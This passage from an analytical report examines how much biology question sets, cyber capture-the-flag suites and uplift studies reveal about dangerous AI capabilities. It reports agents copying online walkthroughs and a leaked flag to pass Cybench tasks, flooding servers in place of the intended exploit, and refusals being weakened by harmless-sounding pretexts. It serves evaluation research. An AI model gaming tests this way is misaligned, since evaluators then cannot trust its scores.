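Now suppose the baking question listed five statements, such as "waiting another hour would help" and "fresh yeast in lukewarm water would probably work", and the test-taker had to judge all five correctly. A blind guesser would succeed with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A correct answer would then multiply the odds that the test-taker knew the material rather than guessed by 32, instead of by 4 for a four-option question. Scores from the two formats are also not comparable. A score of 22% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, but about seven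 times the guessing rate on five-statement ones.

All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial knowledge. A test-taker who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five statements in a question right only 33% of the time. At 60% per statement, the score falls to 8%, which looks close to the score of someone who knows nothing. Multiple-response questions therefore guard better against lucky high scores than against misleadingly low ones, which is a problem when an evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. If the evaluators saved the individual selections, an analyst can score each statement separately to measure partial knowledge.

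Some question sets use open answers instead of multiple choice. In SecureBio's World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on rare expert knowledge, graders check each free-form answer against a list of things it must and must not contain. At RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked 11 AI systems to write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. A written protocol is a much richer work product than a multiple-choice letter, since a grader can see which steps are missing or out of order. But the systems' scores correlated with their general reasoning ability, so a good protocol may be weaker evidence of biological ability in particular than its subject suggests.

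Laurent and colleagues give an idea of how much the format can matter. They replaced most of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions with open ones and set them in more realistic contexts, for example by giving the system a whole paper instead of a single figure. Accuracy fell by between 26 and 46 percentage points, depending on the AI system and type of task. It is unclear how much of this fall comes from removing the answer options, because many of the questions are also new and harder.

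### Answering without reading the question

Blind guessing is the simplest rival explanation for a correct answer, but the options may also give the answer away. Researchers check whether they do by showing the system the options without the question.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this check on WMDP-Bio with three AI systems. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%, all three chose the correct answer without seeing the question. Three independent guessers would all be right on about 1 question in 64, or 20 in total. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%.

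An earlier paper, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), found similar patterns. By its count, the longest option was correct in 42% of the questions, and options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time. It also tested a small Google system, Gemma 2B, on all 24 orderings of each question's options. The system answered 172 questions correctly under every ordering, which would normally be convincing evidence of knowledge, but it did the same for 39 of them with the question removed.

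A system that answered the 405 questions correctly from the options alone and guessed on the other 868 would score about 49%, so a score below 50% on the full set is weak evidence of biology knowledge. The best systems score much higher, and GPT-4 had already reached 82% when Li and colleagues tested it in 2024, so shortcuts cannot fully explain their scores.

A system that chooses correctly without the question may also be using real knowledge rather than a shallow trick. From the four options in the baking example, a reader could work out that the question is about yeast that failed to grow, and then use knowledge of yeast to choose B. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of systems that answered two general question sets without seeing the questions. When the systems chose correctly, they had inferred the missing question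 83% of the time on one set and 77% on the other. When they chose wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question as defective only if AI systems can choose the correct option without the question and also fail to reconstruct what the question was. An analyst could apply this test to the 405 questions to find out how many are really defective.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the system never sees the options together. Software measures how probable the system finds each answer on its own, corrected for length. They used both versions to compare two ways of keeping hazardous knowledge out of small AI systems. One filters the training data, and the other, circuit breaking, trains a system to disrupt its own processing of hazardous material. Circuit breaking looked slightly better on the multiple-choice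 version, and filtering looked slightly better on the other. A developer could therefore reach a different conclusion about which safeguard removes more knowledge just by changing the format.

### Why the warrant from human exams does not carry over

Even if a developer could show that every correct answer came from real knowledge of biology, the step from knowledge to laboratory work would still need a warrant. Examiners take this step with people all the time. The argument against doing the same with AI systems runs as follows:

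1. People who can answer practical questions about laboratory work are usually better at the work than people who can't.
2. This is largely because the same training produces both. A student learns why cultures fail while trying to grow them.
3. An examiner can therefore treat correct answers as a sign of training, and infer bench skill from the training.
4. An AI system learns its answers mostly from text, without any time at a bench. The novice who uses it has had little or no bench training either.
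5. Correct answers from the system are therefore not a sign of bench training, and the inference in step 3 no longer works.
6. To infer practical capability from the answers, a developer needs separate evidence that the knowledge itself leads to success.

An example with invented figures shows how much the ordinary inference from passing a written test to having practical skill depends on training. Of 1,000 people, 100 have laboratory training. Among these, 90% would pass the test and 90% can carry out a procedure. Among the other 900, 5% would pass and 2% can carry out the procedure. Within each group, passing and skill are unrelated. In total, 135 people pass and about 82 of them can carry out the procedure, so passing raises the probability of skill from 11% to 61%. But if the examiner already knows that a person has no training, passing leaves the probability at 2%. Likewise, when a novice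 reads correct answers off a screen, giving those answers doesn't make the novice more likely to have the skill, unless the answers themselves help.

They probably do help somewhat, which is the main weakness of the argument. Step 2 includes the qualifier "largely", but the invented figures assume that knowledge makes no difference at all. A student who learns that the water was too hot can fix the problem on the next attempt. The more often a sentence of advice can fix a failure, the more we can learn about practical capability from a question set.

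The AI system doesn't need bench skill, because the threshold concerns a novice who does the physical work. But the developer then needs a different warrant and still has to supply it. The novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately, and the system has to identify the cause without a list of options. The novice then has to carry out the advice, and a question set doesn't test any of these steps.

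The evidence so far suggests they matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to AI systems from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. By then, leading systems already scored higher than virologists on the VCT.

### Testing the argument against the virologists

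The virologists who took the VCT are a useful check on step 1, since their training gives good reason to think they can do laboratory work. Ho and Berg report that these virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access and questions in their own areas of expertise. If competent laboratory work required a high score, most of them would not be competent.

The scoring rule may account for part of this. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, a score of 22% would correspond to judging 74% of the individual statements correctly. The questions may also concentrate on unusual failures, or on points about which good virologists disagree. Virologists with higher scores may still be better at the bench than those with lower scores. Finding out would require comparing their VCT scores with their laboratory results, which would provide the kind of backing the warrant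 needs.

Chan and colleagues report that the best AI system in the original VCT study scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert tested. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. GPT-5.5 also outscored all the experts on two related sets. It scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers everyday laboratory methods, and 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse.

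There are two statistical reasons for caution, but neither changes the result much. First, the experts often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are unreliable. On World Class Bio, the one expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. But unreliable scores should put a few lucky experts near the top, which makes it harder for a system to beat them all. Second, SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points on the 52.0% seems to reflect only the variation between repeated runs. If the 322 questions are a random sample of all the questions SecureBio could have asked, the standard error is closer to 3 points, which is still far smaller than the 30-point gap to the experts' average.

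The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than virologists at recognising correct statements about laboratory problems. The VCT probably does not measure bench skill directly, because GPT-5.5 scored highest in the sample without ever having done bench work. A sensible interpretation is that virologists normally develop knowledge and bench skill together, and that GPT-5.5 has acquired much of the knowledge without the bench skill. This interpretation fits steps 4 and 5 of the argument.

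It also means that "expert level" is a less informative label for an AI system than for a person. Cai says that even GPT-4o, a 2024 system, matched the median virologist in the virologist's own narrow field. A developer who treated that result as equivalent to having a virologist on the team would have expected much more than GPT-4o could provide.

### Refusals and other reasons for a low score

An AI system can also refuse questions that it could answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If an evaluator counts each refusal as a wrong answer, Opus 4 cannot score above 10%, but on the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. The scoring rule therefore determines whether Opus 4 appears ignorant or among the most knowledgeable systems tested.

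SecureBio reports refusal-corrected scores, which count only the answered questions. These are better evidence of knowledge, but interpreting them this way assumes that a system would do equally well on the questions it refused. It may not, since a system is more likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, which could be harder or easier than the rest. If a system refuses 90% of a set and gets 70% of the remainder right, its score could have been anywhere from 7% to 97% had it answered everything. With the same accuracy and a refusal rate of 35%, the range is roughly 45% to 80%.

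The most direct solution is to test a system that doesn't refuse. For the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI disabled the filter that normally blocks biological content, and the system itself refused only 0.1% of the HPCT. Refusals, like xAI's answer rate, are evidence about safeguards, which a user may get past. SecureBio's experts found that in open-ended conversations, harmless-sounding explanations for a request sometimes weakened GPT-5.5's refusals.

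Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge inside a system. After applying their unlearning method, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the system's internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the method did more than stop the system from giving the answers.

Low scores can be misleading even when a system never refuses. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking lowered scores on WMDP-Bio, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the effect. An evaluator who saw only the first scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Filtering the training data worked better, since the same further training did not raise the filtered systems' scores. But these systems did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A closed-book test can therefore show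 that a system hasn't stored some knowledge, but not that it would be useless with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the system's contribution would depend on how much it helps that person find and understand the material.

Even the instructions in the prompt can lower a score. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports a test in which the prompt told a system to rely only on evidence from the search tool. When the search results were off-topic, the system chose "insufficient information", so it answered fewer questions and was no more accurate overall.

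### The critics and SecureBio's reply

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two sets, but they think that in all three, a system that does badly probably adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous. They emphasise access to a well-equipped laboratory and tacit knowledge, both of which question sets mostly miss. Tacit knowledge is difficult to put into words. They particularly emphasise the "somatic" kind, which comes from physical practice, such as a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready.

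Both WMDP-Bio and the VCT cover tacit knowledge in a looser sense, such as the reasons for failure that experienced people know but rarely publish. A question writer can put this knowledge into words, so an AI system can pass it on to a novice. In the proficiency model for the High threshold, it belongs mainly under troubleshooting, while the feel of the dough, which a question writer cannot turn into an answer option, belongs mainly under laboratory technique.

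People disagree about how much somatic tacit knowledge matters. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate its importance, because virologists do not seem to rank it clearly above other obstacles. Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution are still substantial barriers, although they also cite an analysis that describes these barriers as overstated. A higher score on any of the three question sets would not settle this, since none tests physical work.

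Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a broader criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Obtaining information is usually an early stage of a biological attack, and they knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information through AI with success at later stages. They recommend analysing the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities. They also concluded that the AI systems of the time, the GPT-4 generation, posed no immediate risk, but that is weak evidence about current systems. Their criticism still applies, because a higher score on the same kind of question doesn't show that better access to information leads to success at later stages.

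Li and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They argue that automation and commercial laboratory services may make equipment less of an obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles that remain. If they are right, the link between knowledge and success will strengthen over time, and developers will need to recheck the warrant every few years.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is the most direct reply to the critics. It ranks evidence in four ascending tiers: theoretical arguments, evaluations, real-world uplift studies and actual incidents. SecureBio agrees that uplift studies are more convincing than evaluations, but a large uplift study costs millions of dollars, and a new generation of AI systems may appear two months after it ends. A question set costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run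 again. SecureBio compares it to a test-tube study in drug development, which comes between theory and a clinical trial. A bad score can also help rule out a capability, provided the evaluators tried seriously to elicit the system's best performance.

The argument about cost is persuasive, because the realistic alternative for most new systems is no measurement. But running a test more often doesn't strengthen its warrant, and SecureBio admits that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. The argument about ruling out has a more practical problem, because it only works when scores are low. GPT-5.5 has now outscored every expert on three of SecureBio's sets, so developers can't use those sets to rule out much for systems that capable. They can still use them to rule out risks from smaller systems and those with filtered training data.

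SecureBio also proposes a way to supply the missing backing. Researchers who run an uplift study could record what participants ask the AI system and where its advice helps or fails. They could then write questions about those moments and check whether scores on them predict how much a system helps people in the laboratory. SecureBio calls such scores "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will work. This would provide the evidence that step 6 of the argument requires, but it would take several uplift studies with different AI systems, because each system provides only one data point.

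### Which claims a selected answer supports

A correct answer supports the claim that an AI system has a particular piece of knowledge and can apply it once somebody has set out the problem. The claim is stronger if the format makes guessing unlikely, if the system fails when it sees only the options, and if the question was never in its training data. Li and colleagues concede that the last condition is doubtful for WMDP-Bio, because many of its questions come from freely available papers. Many correct answers support a broader claim about knowledge of the subject, but only for the parts that the questions cover. In the proficiency model for the High threshold, those parts are mainly troubleshooting, some ideation, and what a novice would need to know for acquisition and magnification. WMDP-Bio's questions on historical bioweapons and bioterrorism also cover many aspects of release, although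 the set omits further information about releasing potential pandemic agents. None of the three sets provides evidence about laboratory technique or about the novice's use of assistance.

Multiple-choice answers alone can't show that a system would give a person the information it has. The developer would also have to show that the system can produce the answer without being given options and that a user can get past its refusals. The threshold is about whether a novice would then succeed more often, and to support that claim the developer has to bring in evidence from studies of people.

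A low score supports the claim that a system lacks the knowledge if the system rarely refused, the evaluators scored partial knowledge, and extra training or better prompts do not raise the score. A low score helps show that the system is below the threshold only if neither the system nor the novice could look up the missing knowledge.

A high score is most useful as a reason to do further tests. Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP this way, with biosecurity experts examining systems that score above some level more closely. OpenAI's indicative thresholds work similarly. The warrant for this use is much easier to defend, because the developer only has to argue that a system with the dangerous capability would probably get a high score. If many harmless systems also get high scores, the only harm is the cost of the extra tests.

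## Recovering the design behind capture-the-flag suites

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks require an AI system to act on a target, so they avoid one of the main weaknesses of the biology question sets, which mostly test whether the system can recognise correct statements. They also suit OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which describes what an AI system can do alone, so the developer doesn't have to infer how a novice would use its help. But the developer still has to show that success against a prepared target is evidence of how the AI would perform against the hardened systems described in the threshold.

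### How Cybench works

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks for *Cybench* from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. They chose competitions for professionals, and picked recent ones so that AI systems were less likely to have seen the tasks in training. They argue that carefully chosen capture-the-flag tasks are good proxies for real hacking, partly because some involve flaws found in real software.

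In each task, the system gets a short description, some files and often a server to attack. It works in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. One task has a login page that uses one-time passwords. The system receives a copy of the site's code, which reveals the username and password and contains an error in the one-time password check. The copy holds only a dummy flag, so the system has to notice both weaknesses and use them against the running server to get the real one. Software gives a score of 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. The reported result is the percentage of tasks solved, so a two-minute puzzle counts as much as a day-long one.

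Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task and run these scripts automatically to check that the tasks still work. A failure is therefore unlikely to come from a broken task.

They measure difficulty by first-solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the eight AI systems they tested in 2024 solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, so the measure predicted difficulty well for those systems. But it reflects the best team among a particular set of competitors, not a typical professional, and Zhang and colleagues warn that times from different competitions are hard to compare. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which used Cybench to assess a system for writing code, notes that difficulty labels based on human times do not always match AI performance.

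The number of attempts matters as well. In the main Cybench experiments, each system had one attempt per task and at most 15 rounds of commands. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, its score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. The Code World Model assessment allowed ten attempts. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, point out that Anthropic's reported results included up to 30 attempts on some challenges. If a system solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

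1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% with ten attempts and 79% with 30. A CTF score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

### OpenAI's suite

According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI divides its own CTF suite into high-school, university and professional tasks, but it had not released them, so outsiders could not easily run the same test. OpenAI reported 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Even if the suite had only 30 tasks, a rise that large would very rarely happen by chance.

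GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialised coding system, so its higher score may reflect improvement at long command-line sessions, at security, or at both. This distinction matters little for a claim about autonomous attacks, since an attacker benefits from either. It would matter more if the rise came from extra attempts or a larger computing budget, because the score would then have changed without any change in the system. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which cyber agents kept improving as their token budget grew by orders of magnitude.

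### Why a flag is stronger evidence than a selected option

Blind guessing almost never produces a correct flag, though it often produces a correct multiple-choice answer. Many Cybench flags are readable phrases instead of random characters, so a system could guess one from the theme of the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI systems, searched its old Cybench logs for such attempts. All 14 systems it analyzed had tried to guess a flag at least once, and none had succeeded.

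A flag also guards against false reports of success, such as an AI agent claiming to have broken into a server when it hasn't. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses flags for this reason, even in tasks that are otherwise quite unlike a competition. Its software generates a new flag for each successful attack and puts it where the agent can read it only after breaking in.

When a flag can't be guessed, the strength of the evidence it provides depends on the other ways a system could get it. Suppose a system with the relevant skill solves a task 80% of the time, and a system without it finds a leaked or published flag 1% of the time. A correct flag then multiplies the odds that the system has the skill by 80. Removing the leaks would strengthen this evidence, but making the flag longer wouldn't.

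A captured flag also shows little about how the agent found it. At a 2025 industrial security competition, an agent called CAI solved a 400-point reverse-engineering challenge in under seven minutes by searching the program file for readable text that contained the word "flag". This was a legitimate solution, and a hint pointed towards it. It earned the same points as analysing the whole program would have, but it is weak evidence that the agent can work out how an unfamiliar program behaves.

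The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that made one careful request from one that sent thousands, or an agent that left the target intact from one that corrupted its database. It leaves out failed attempts too. None of this matters in a competition, but in a real attack, noise and damage can alert the defenders.

### Solutions from the internet and from memory

Competitors often publish walkthroughs of challenges they have solved. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report that agents used these walkthroughs during Cybench runs. GPT-5 solved tasks this way in three cases and OpenAI's older o3 in one. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the competition's flag format and submitted the result. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left the solution to one task in a configuration file, where agents found it.

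These cases made up only 0.3% of the Cybench logs. This is a lower bound, since CAISI checked the cases its software found but may have missed others. Even so, copied flags probably had little effect on the overall scores. They could matter much more for a conclusion that depends on a few hard tasks, such as the claim that a system can solve a task that took the best human team a day.

Real attackers search for known weaknesses and working exploits, so looking things up doesn't always weaken the evidence, and an evaluator who blocks the internet may underestimate a system. The evidence is flawed when the system finds a published answer to the exact target, which an attacker would rarely have. CAISI similarly defines this kind of cheating by whether the information would be available in the realistic setting.

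Blocking internet access doesn't stop a system from using a solution it remembers from training. Generating a new flag prevents it from reciting the old one, but it can still follow the remembered solution. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites CTFusion, a benchmark whose developers detected 71 cases of memorisation and a 29% drop in success after removing them. Zhang and colleagues mention an example from another benchmark, in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, so memory is not the only possible explanation.

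An agent may also capture a flag because of practice. He et al. note that developers now use CTF platforms to train agents as well as to test them. An agent that has practised on thousands of challenges may have learned real security skills, but it may also have learned the habits of people who write challenges, such as leaving a hint in the title. Either could lead it to the flag, so a captured flag doesn't show which one it used.

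### Scoring the log

As with the Cisco exam, the log is a second work product that can show how the test-taker reached the result. A CTF log usually contains the agent's commands, their output and often the agent's written reasoning. An analyst can use the log to score whether the agent found the intended flaw, how many approaches failed, whether it recognised a dead end, and whether it damaged anything.

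In some tasks on CVE-Bench, where agents attack known flaws in web software, the agent proves its success by making the server stop responding. CAISI found that several agents did this by flooding the server with data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Such cases accounted for 4.8% of the logs, sixteen times the share on Cybench. The server did go down, but that wasn't evidence of the skill the task was meant to test.

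Logs are just as useful for understanding failures. In the Code World Model assessment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps. The assessment calls these responses "soft refusals". The scoring software finds no flag and gives 0, the same score it gives when a system tries hard and fails. Kirgis and colleagues list other causes of misleadingly low scores, including missing tools, conflicting instructions and time limits. In their case study of an airline customer-service benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by about half how reliably the best agents could succeed.

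Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the log analysis is for before starting it, because the purpose determines how much evidence the analyst needs. A single confirmed example is enough to show that an agent can delete a database. To show that copied solutions did not inflate a score, the analyst must search enough logs, with a reliable enough method, to be confident that few cases remain. For a threshold decision, the same reasoning suggests reading the failed logs most carefully when ruling out a capability and the successful logs most carefully when ruling one in.

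A log can't show what the task never included. For example, if no defender was monitoring the target, the log may show that the agent made a lot of noise, but not whether a defender would have noticed or how the agent would have reacted to being blocked.

### What an operation leaves open

CTF organisers must make a challenge solvable and fair, so they settle in advance several things a real attacker would have to deal with. The table matches these to the slots of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold.

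| What a CTF task fixes | What a real operation leaves open | Slot in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | The target may have no flaw that the attacker can find | Task: finding flaws in many hardened systems |
| The organiser supplies the target | The attacker has to choose and research it | Conditions: only a high-level goal |
| Nobody defends the target | Software or people may detect and block the attack | Conditions: hardened systems, with no entry for active defenders |
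| Retries are free | A failed attempt may alert the defenders | How reliably: empty |
| The goal is to obtain a string | The attacker has to use the access for something | Outcome of an attack: empty |

A competitor who knows that a solution exists can safely keep looking when stuck, while someone examining real software has to decide when to give up. Liu, Huang and colleagues call this advantage a "presumption of guilt", because the agent can assume that its target is vulnerable. To remove it, they placed vulnerable machines among fully updated ones. Several systems could exploit a particular flaw on a machine by itself, but none succeeded when the same machine was part of a group.

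Free retries are harder to judge. Take the system with a 5% chance of success per attempt, and suppose that each failure has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. If *d* is the chance of being caught after a failure, the probability of eventual success with unlimited retries is

*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)],

which is about 21%. The same system would succeed 79% of the time with 30 free attempts.

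But some attackers can retry as often as they like. For example, someone developing an exploit can practise on a private copy of the software. An evaluation can therefore allow many attempts when it tests the Critical threshold's exploit condition, but not when it tests the attack condition. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that criminals who attack many targets can profit from a very low success rate. At a 5% success rate per target, an attacker who tries 10,000 targets would break into about 500. OpenAI's High threshold is partly about scaling operations, so for that threshold the success rate and cost of a single attempt may be more informative than whether the system ever gets the flag.

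### From stages to whole attacks

Scoring the stages of a CTF task can make it more informative. Zhang and colleagues did this by dividing each Cybench task into subtasks, such as identifying the file with the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 47% of the subtasks, but it captured only 10% of the flags when it attempted the tasks without subtasks.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap in more detail. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues divided this work into six stages and built 12 vulnerable web scenarios with 346 tasks. Conventional tools collected the initial information about each target. The AI systems then had to gather possible weaknesses, filter out those that didn't apply, decide which to attack next, write an exploit, and revise it if it failed.

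They tested nine systems: Claude 3.7, two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3), two from Qwen (Max and Plus), and four from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo). The average scores were 0.29 for gathering, 0.55 for filtering, 0.25 for deciding, 0.26 for writing a working exploit and 0.60 for revising. The mean of these five scores is 0.39, but He and colleagues report 0.41, perhaps because Yang and colleagues revised their paper during 2026.

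For complete attacks, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o in four set-ups:

| Set-up | Complete attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| PentestGPT, with human experts carrying out its suggestions | 39% |
| PentestGPT, with an agent in place of the experts | 31% |
| VulnBot, fully autonomous | 6% |
| PentestAgent, fully autonomous | 3% |

One reason for the gap between results on individual stages and on complete attacks is that Yang and colleagues gave the systems the experts' answers to each stage before testing the next. A system that had chosen the wrong weakness could still get full marks for its exploit, because it was then given the right one. In a complete attack, the early mistake would have carried over to the exploit.

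Multiplying the stage scores as if they were probabilities would be wrong, though. It would give 0.6%, lower than the result for any of the four set-ups. Most of these scores measure agreement with the experts, such as how closely a list of weaknesses matches theirs, but an attacker needs only one weakness that works. Revising an exploit is also a second chance, so it can only improve the odds. To find out how often a system completes an attack, a developer has to test complete attacks.

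The large differences between the four set-ups also show how much results can depend on elicitation. GPT-4o succeeded in 31% of complete attacks with one piece of supporting software but only 3% with another, PentestAgent. An evaluator who had tried only PentestAgent could have concluded that GPT-4o was almost incapable of such attacks. The low figures for the autonomous agents therefore partly reflect the limits of VulnBot and PentestAgent, and would be a poor basis for concluding that a model is below a threshold.

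### Adding defences

PACEbench tests the missing conditions more directly. It has 17 tasks with one flaw on one machine, plus tasks with several machines, tasks in which the agent has to use one machine to reach the next, and three tasks with a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, with five attempts at each task.

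Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, with 41% on single machines, 26% on several machines, 27% on chains and 0% against firewalls. The other six also scored 0% against firewalls. In one chain, agents took over the outermost server but failed to move further into the network.

Each system had only 15 attempts against firewalls. If every attempt had the same chance of success, zero out of 15 would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The firewalls were also up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses, so the agents had to discover unknown flaws as well as adapt to defences, and a failure could come from difficulty with either. The tasks also tested the agents only against an automatic filter, not against a person who investigates and responds.

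*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a later run of PACEbench, in which agents again failed against every firewall and on the full attack chain. These results don't show what the best current systems can do. Most of the systems in the two original papers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better, as the rise in OpenAI's CTF scores suggests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also succeeded against systems nobody had set up as targets. The lasting result is that scores on undefended machines did not predict scores on defended ones, since systems that scored between 0% and 41% on undefended machines all scored zero on defended ones.

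Contests in which teams attack each other while protecting their own servers come closer to including active defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but 20–40% in these contests. The size of this gap means little, because the scales differ and correct guesses raise scores on the knowledge tests. But the choice of supporting software changed contest results by a factor of up to 2.6, which again suggests that a single low score is weak evidence of a system's limits.

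### Are saturated suites obsolete?

Some researchers think that AI systems have become too good at CTF tasks for the results to be informative. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered their agent, CAI, in five competitions in 2025. It captured 41 of 45 flags in a contest between AI teams and won the $50,000 prize. In the industrial security competition, it briefly led more than 1,200 teams and finished sixth. The researchers describe this style of competition as "a solved game" for well-built agents and want organisers to switch to contests with active opponents.

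Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and their results are less one-sided than their conclusion. In the largest competition, with over 8,000 teams, CAI captured 30 of 77 flags, although it ran for only three hours. Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, make a more careful criticism in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026). They accept that CTF tasks measure isolated offensive skills but think the tasks only weakly reflect realistic penetration testing, where an agent has to choose where to look and separate real weaknesses from false alarms. They propose scoring the weaknesses that an agent reports in a complex target, so that false reports count against it, whereas an agent in a CTF loses no points for following false leads.

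CTF suites can still help rule out a threshold, which is the case for keeping them. A CTF task gives the system a vulnerable target, the necessary tools and no opposition. If a system fails under these conditions, it will probably also fail against a hardened and defended target. The Code World Model assessment could support such an argument, since the system solved 25% of Cybench with ten attempts per task. The three similar systems in the comparison scored between 17% and 27%. But the report goes too far when it treats these results as a sign of the limits of frontier systems in general, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already scored 76% on OpenAI's suite.

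A low average score is also not enough to rule out a capability. The evaluators need to show that refusals, poor supporting software or tight limits didn't cause the failures, and that the failed tasks test skills an attack would need. A system that can't solve cryptography puzzles might still get into a network in other ways. Low scores on exploitation and web tasks are better evidence that a system doesn't meet the exploit condition of the Critical threshold than that it doesn't meet the attack condition, which a system can meet without writing a new exploit.

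The two positions are compatible because they apply to different systems. Once a system solves nearly everything in a suite, its score can't help rule anything out or distinguish it from a much stronger system. For a small system that solves a quarter of the tasks, the suite is still a useful test that takes few resources to run.

### Which capabilities a flag bears on

An ordinary CTF flag is mainly evidence of two of the eight capabilities in the proficiency model for the Critical threshold, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. It supports the claim that a system, with particular tools and a particular number of attempts, can find and exploit a flaw in a target chosen or built to contain one. The log should show that the system didn't copy the answer, and the task should be newer than the system's training data. Flags on machines that the system can reach only through other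 machines also provide evidence of lateral movement. A flag from a single undefended machine provides almost no evidence of strategy, adaptation to defences or sustained operation.

These limits come mostly from the target. If a system captured a flag by finding a new flaw in current, fully updated software with no publicly known flaws, that would be direct evidence that it can develop a zero-day exploit. Success on many such targets would come close to what the exploit condition describes. Some newer benchmarks, such as ExploitGym, use parts of real browsers and operating systems as targets. The attack condition would require a defended network as the target and a system that starts with only a high-level goal. A flag could still confirm that the system completed the attack, but the developer would need the log to check whether it did so without human help and without the defenders noticing.

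## Recovering the design behind uplift studies

Question sets and capture-the-flag suites test an AI system working alone. In an uplift study, the test-taker is a person, and the AI system is one of the tools they may use. This design suits thresholds defined by how much an AI system helps people, such as OpenAI's High level for biology. It also makes the chain of reasoning longer, because the result depends on who the participants are, what resources they have, and what people without the AI system use instead.

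### What changes in the chain

The simplest design randomly assigns participants to two groups, or arms, and gives the AI system to one but not to the other, the control arm. Uplift is the difference between their success rates, so no single participant's work is evidence of it. A novice who grows healthy cells with an AI system's advice might have managed with a textbook, and only the control arm can show how often novices succeed without the system. Chance affects the results of both arms, so the measurement model has to account for uncertainty in both success rates.

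In an uplift study, the task model also has to cover the participants' background, training and pay, the equipment, the time limit, and the rules for the control arm. Changing any of these could change the measured uplift even if the AI system stays the same. OpenAI's High biology threshold doesn't specify most of these details, so whoever runs a trial has to choose them.

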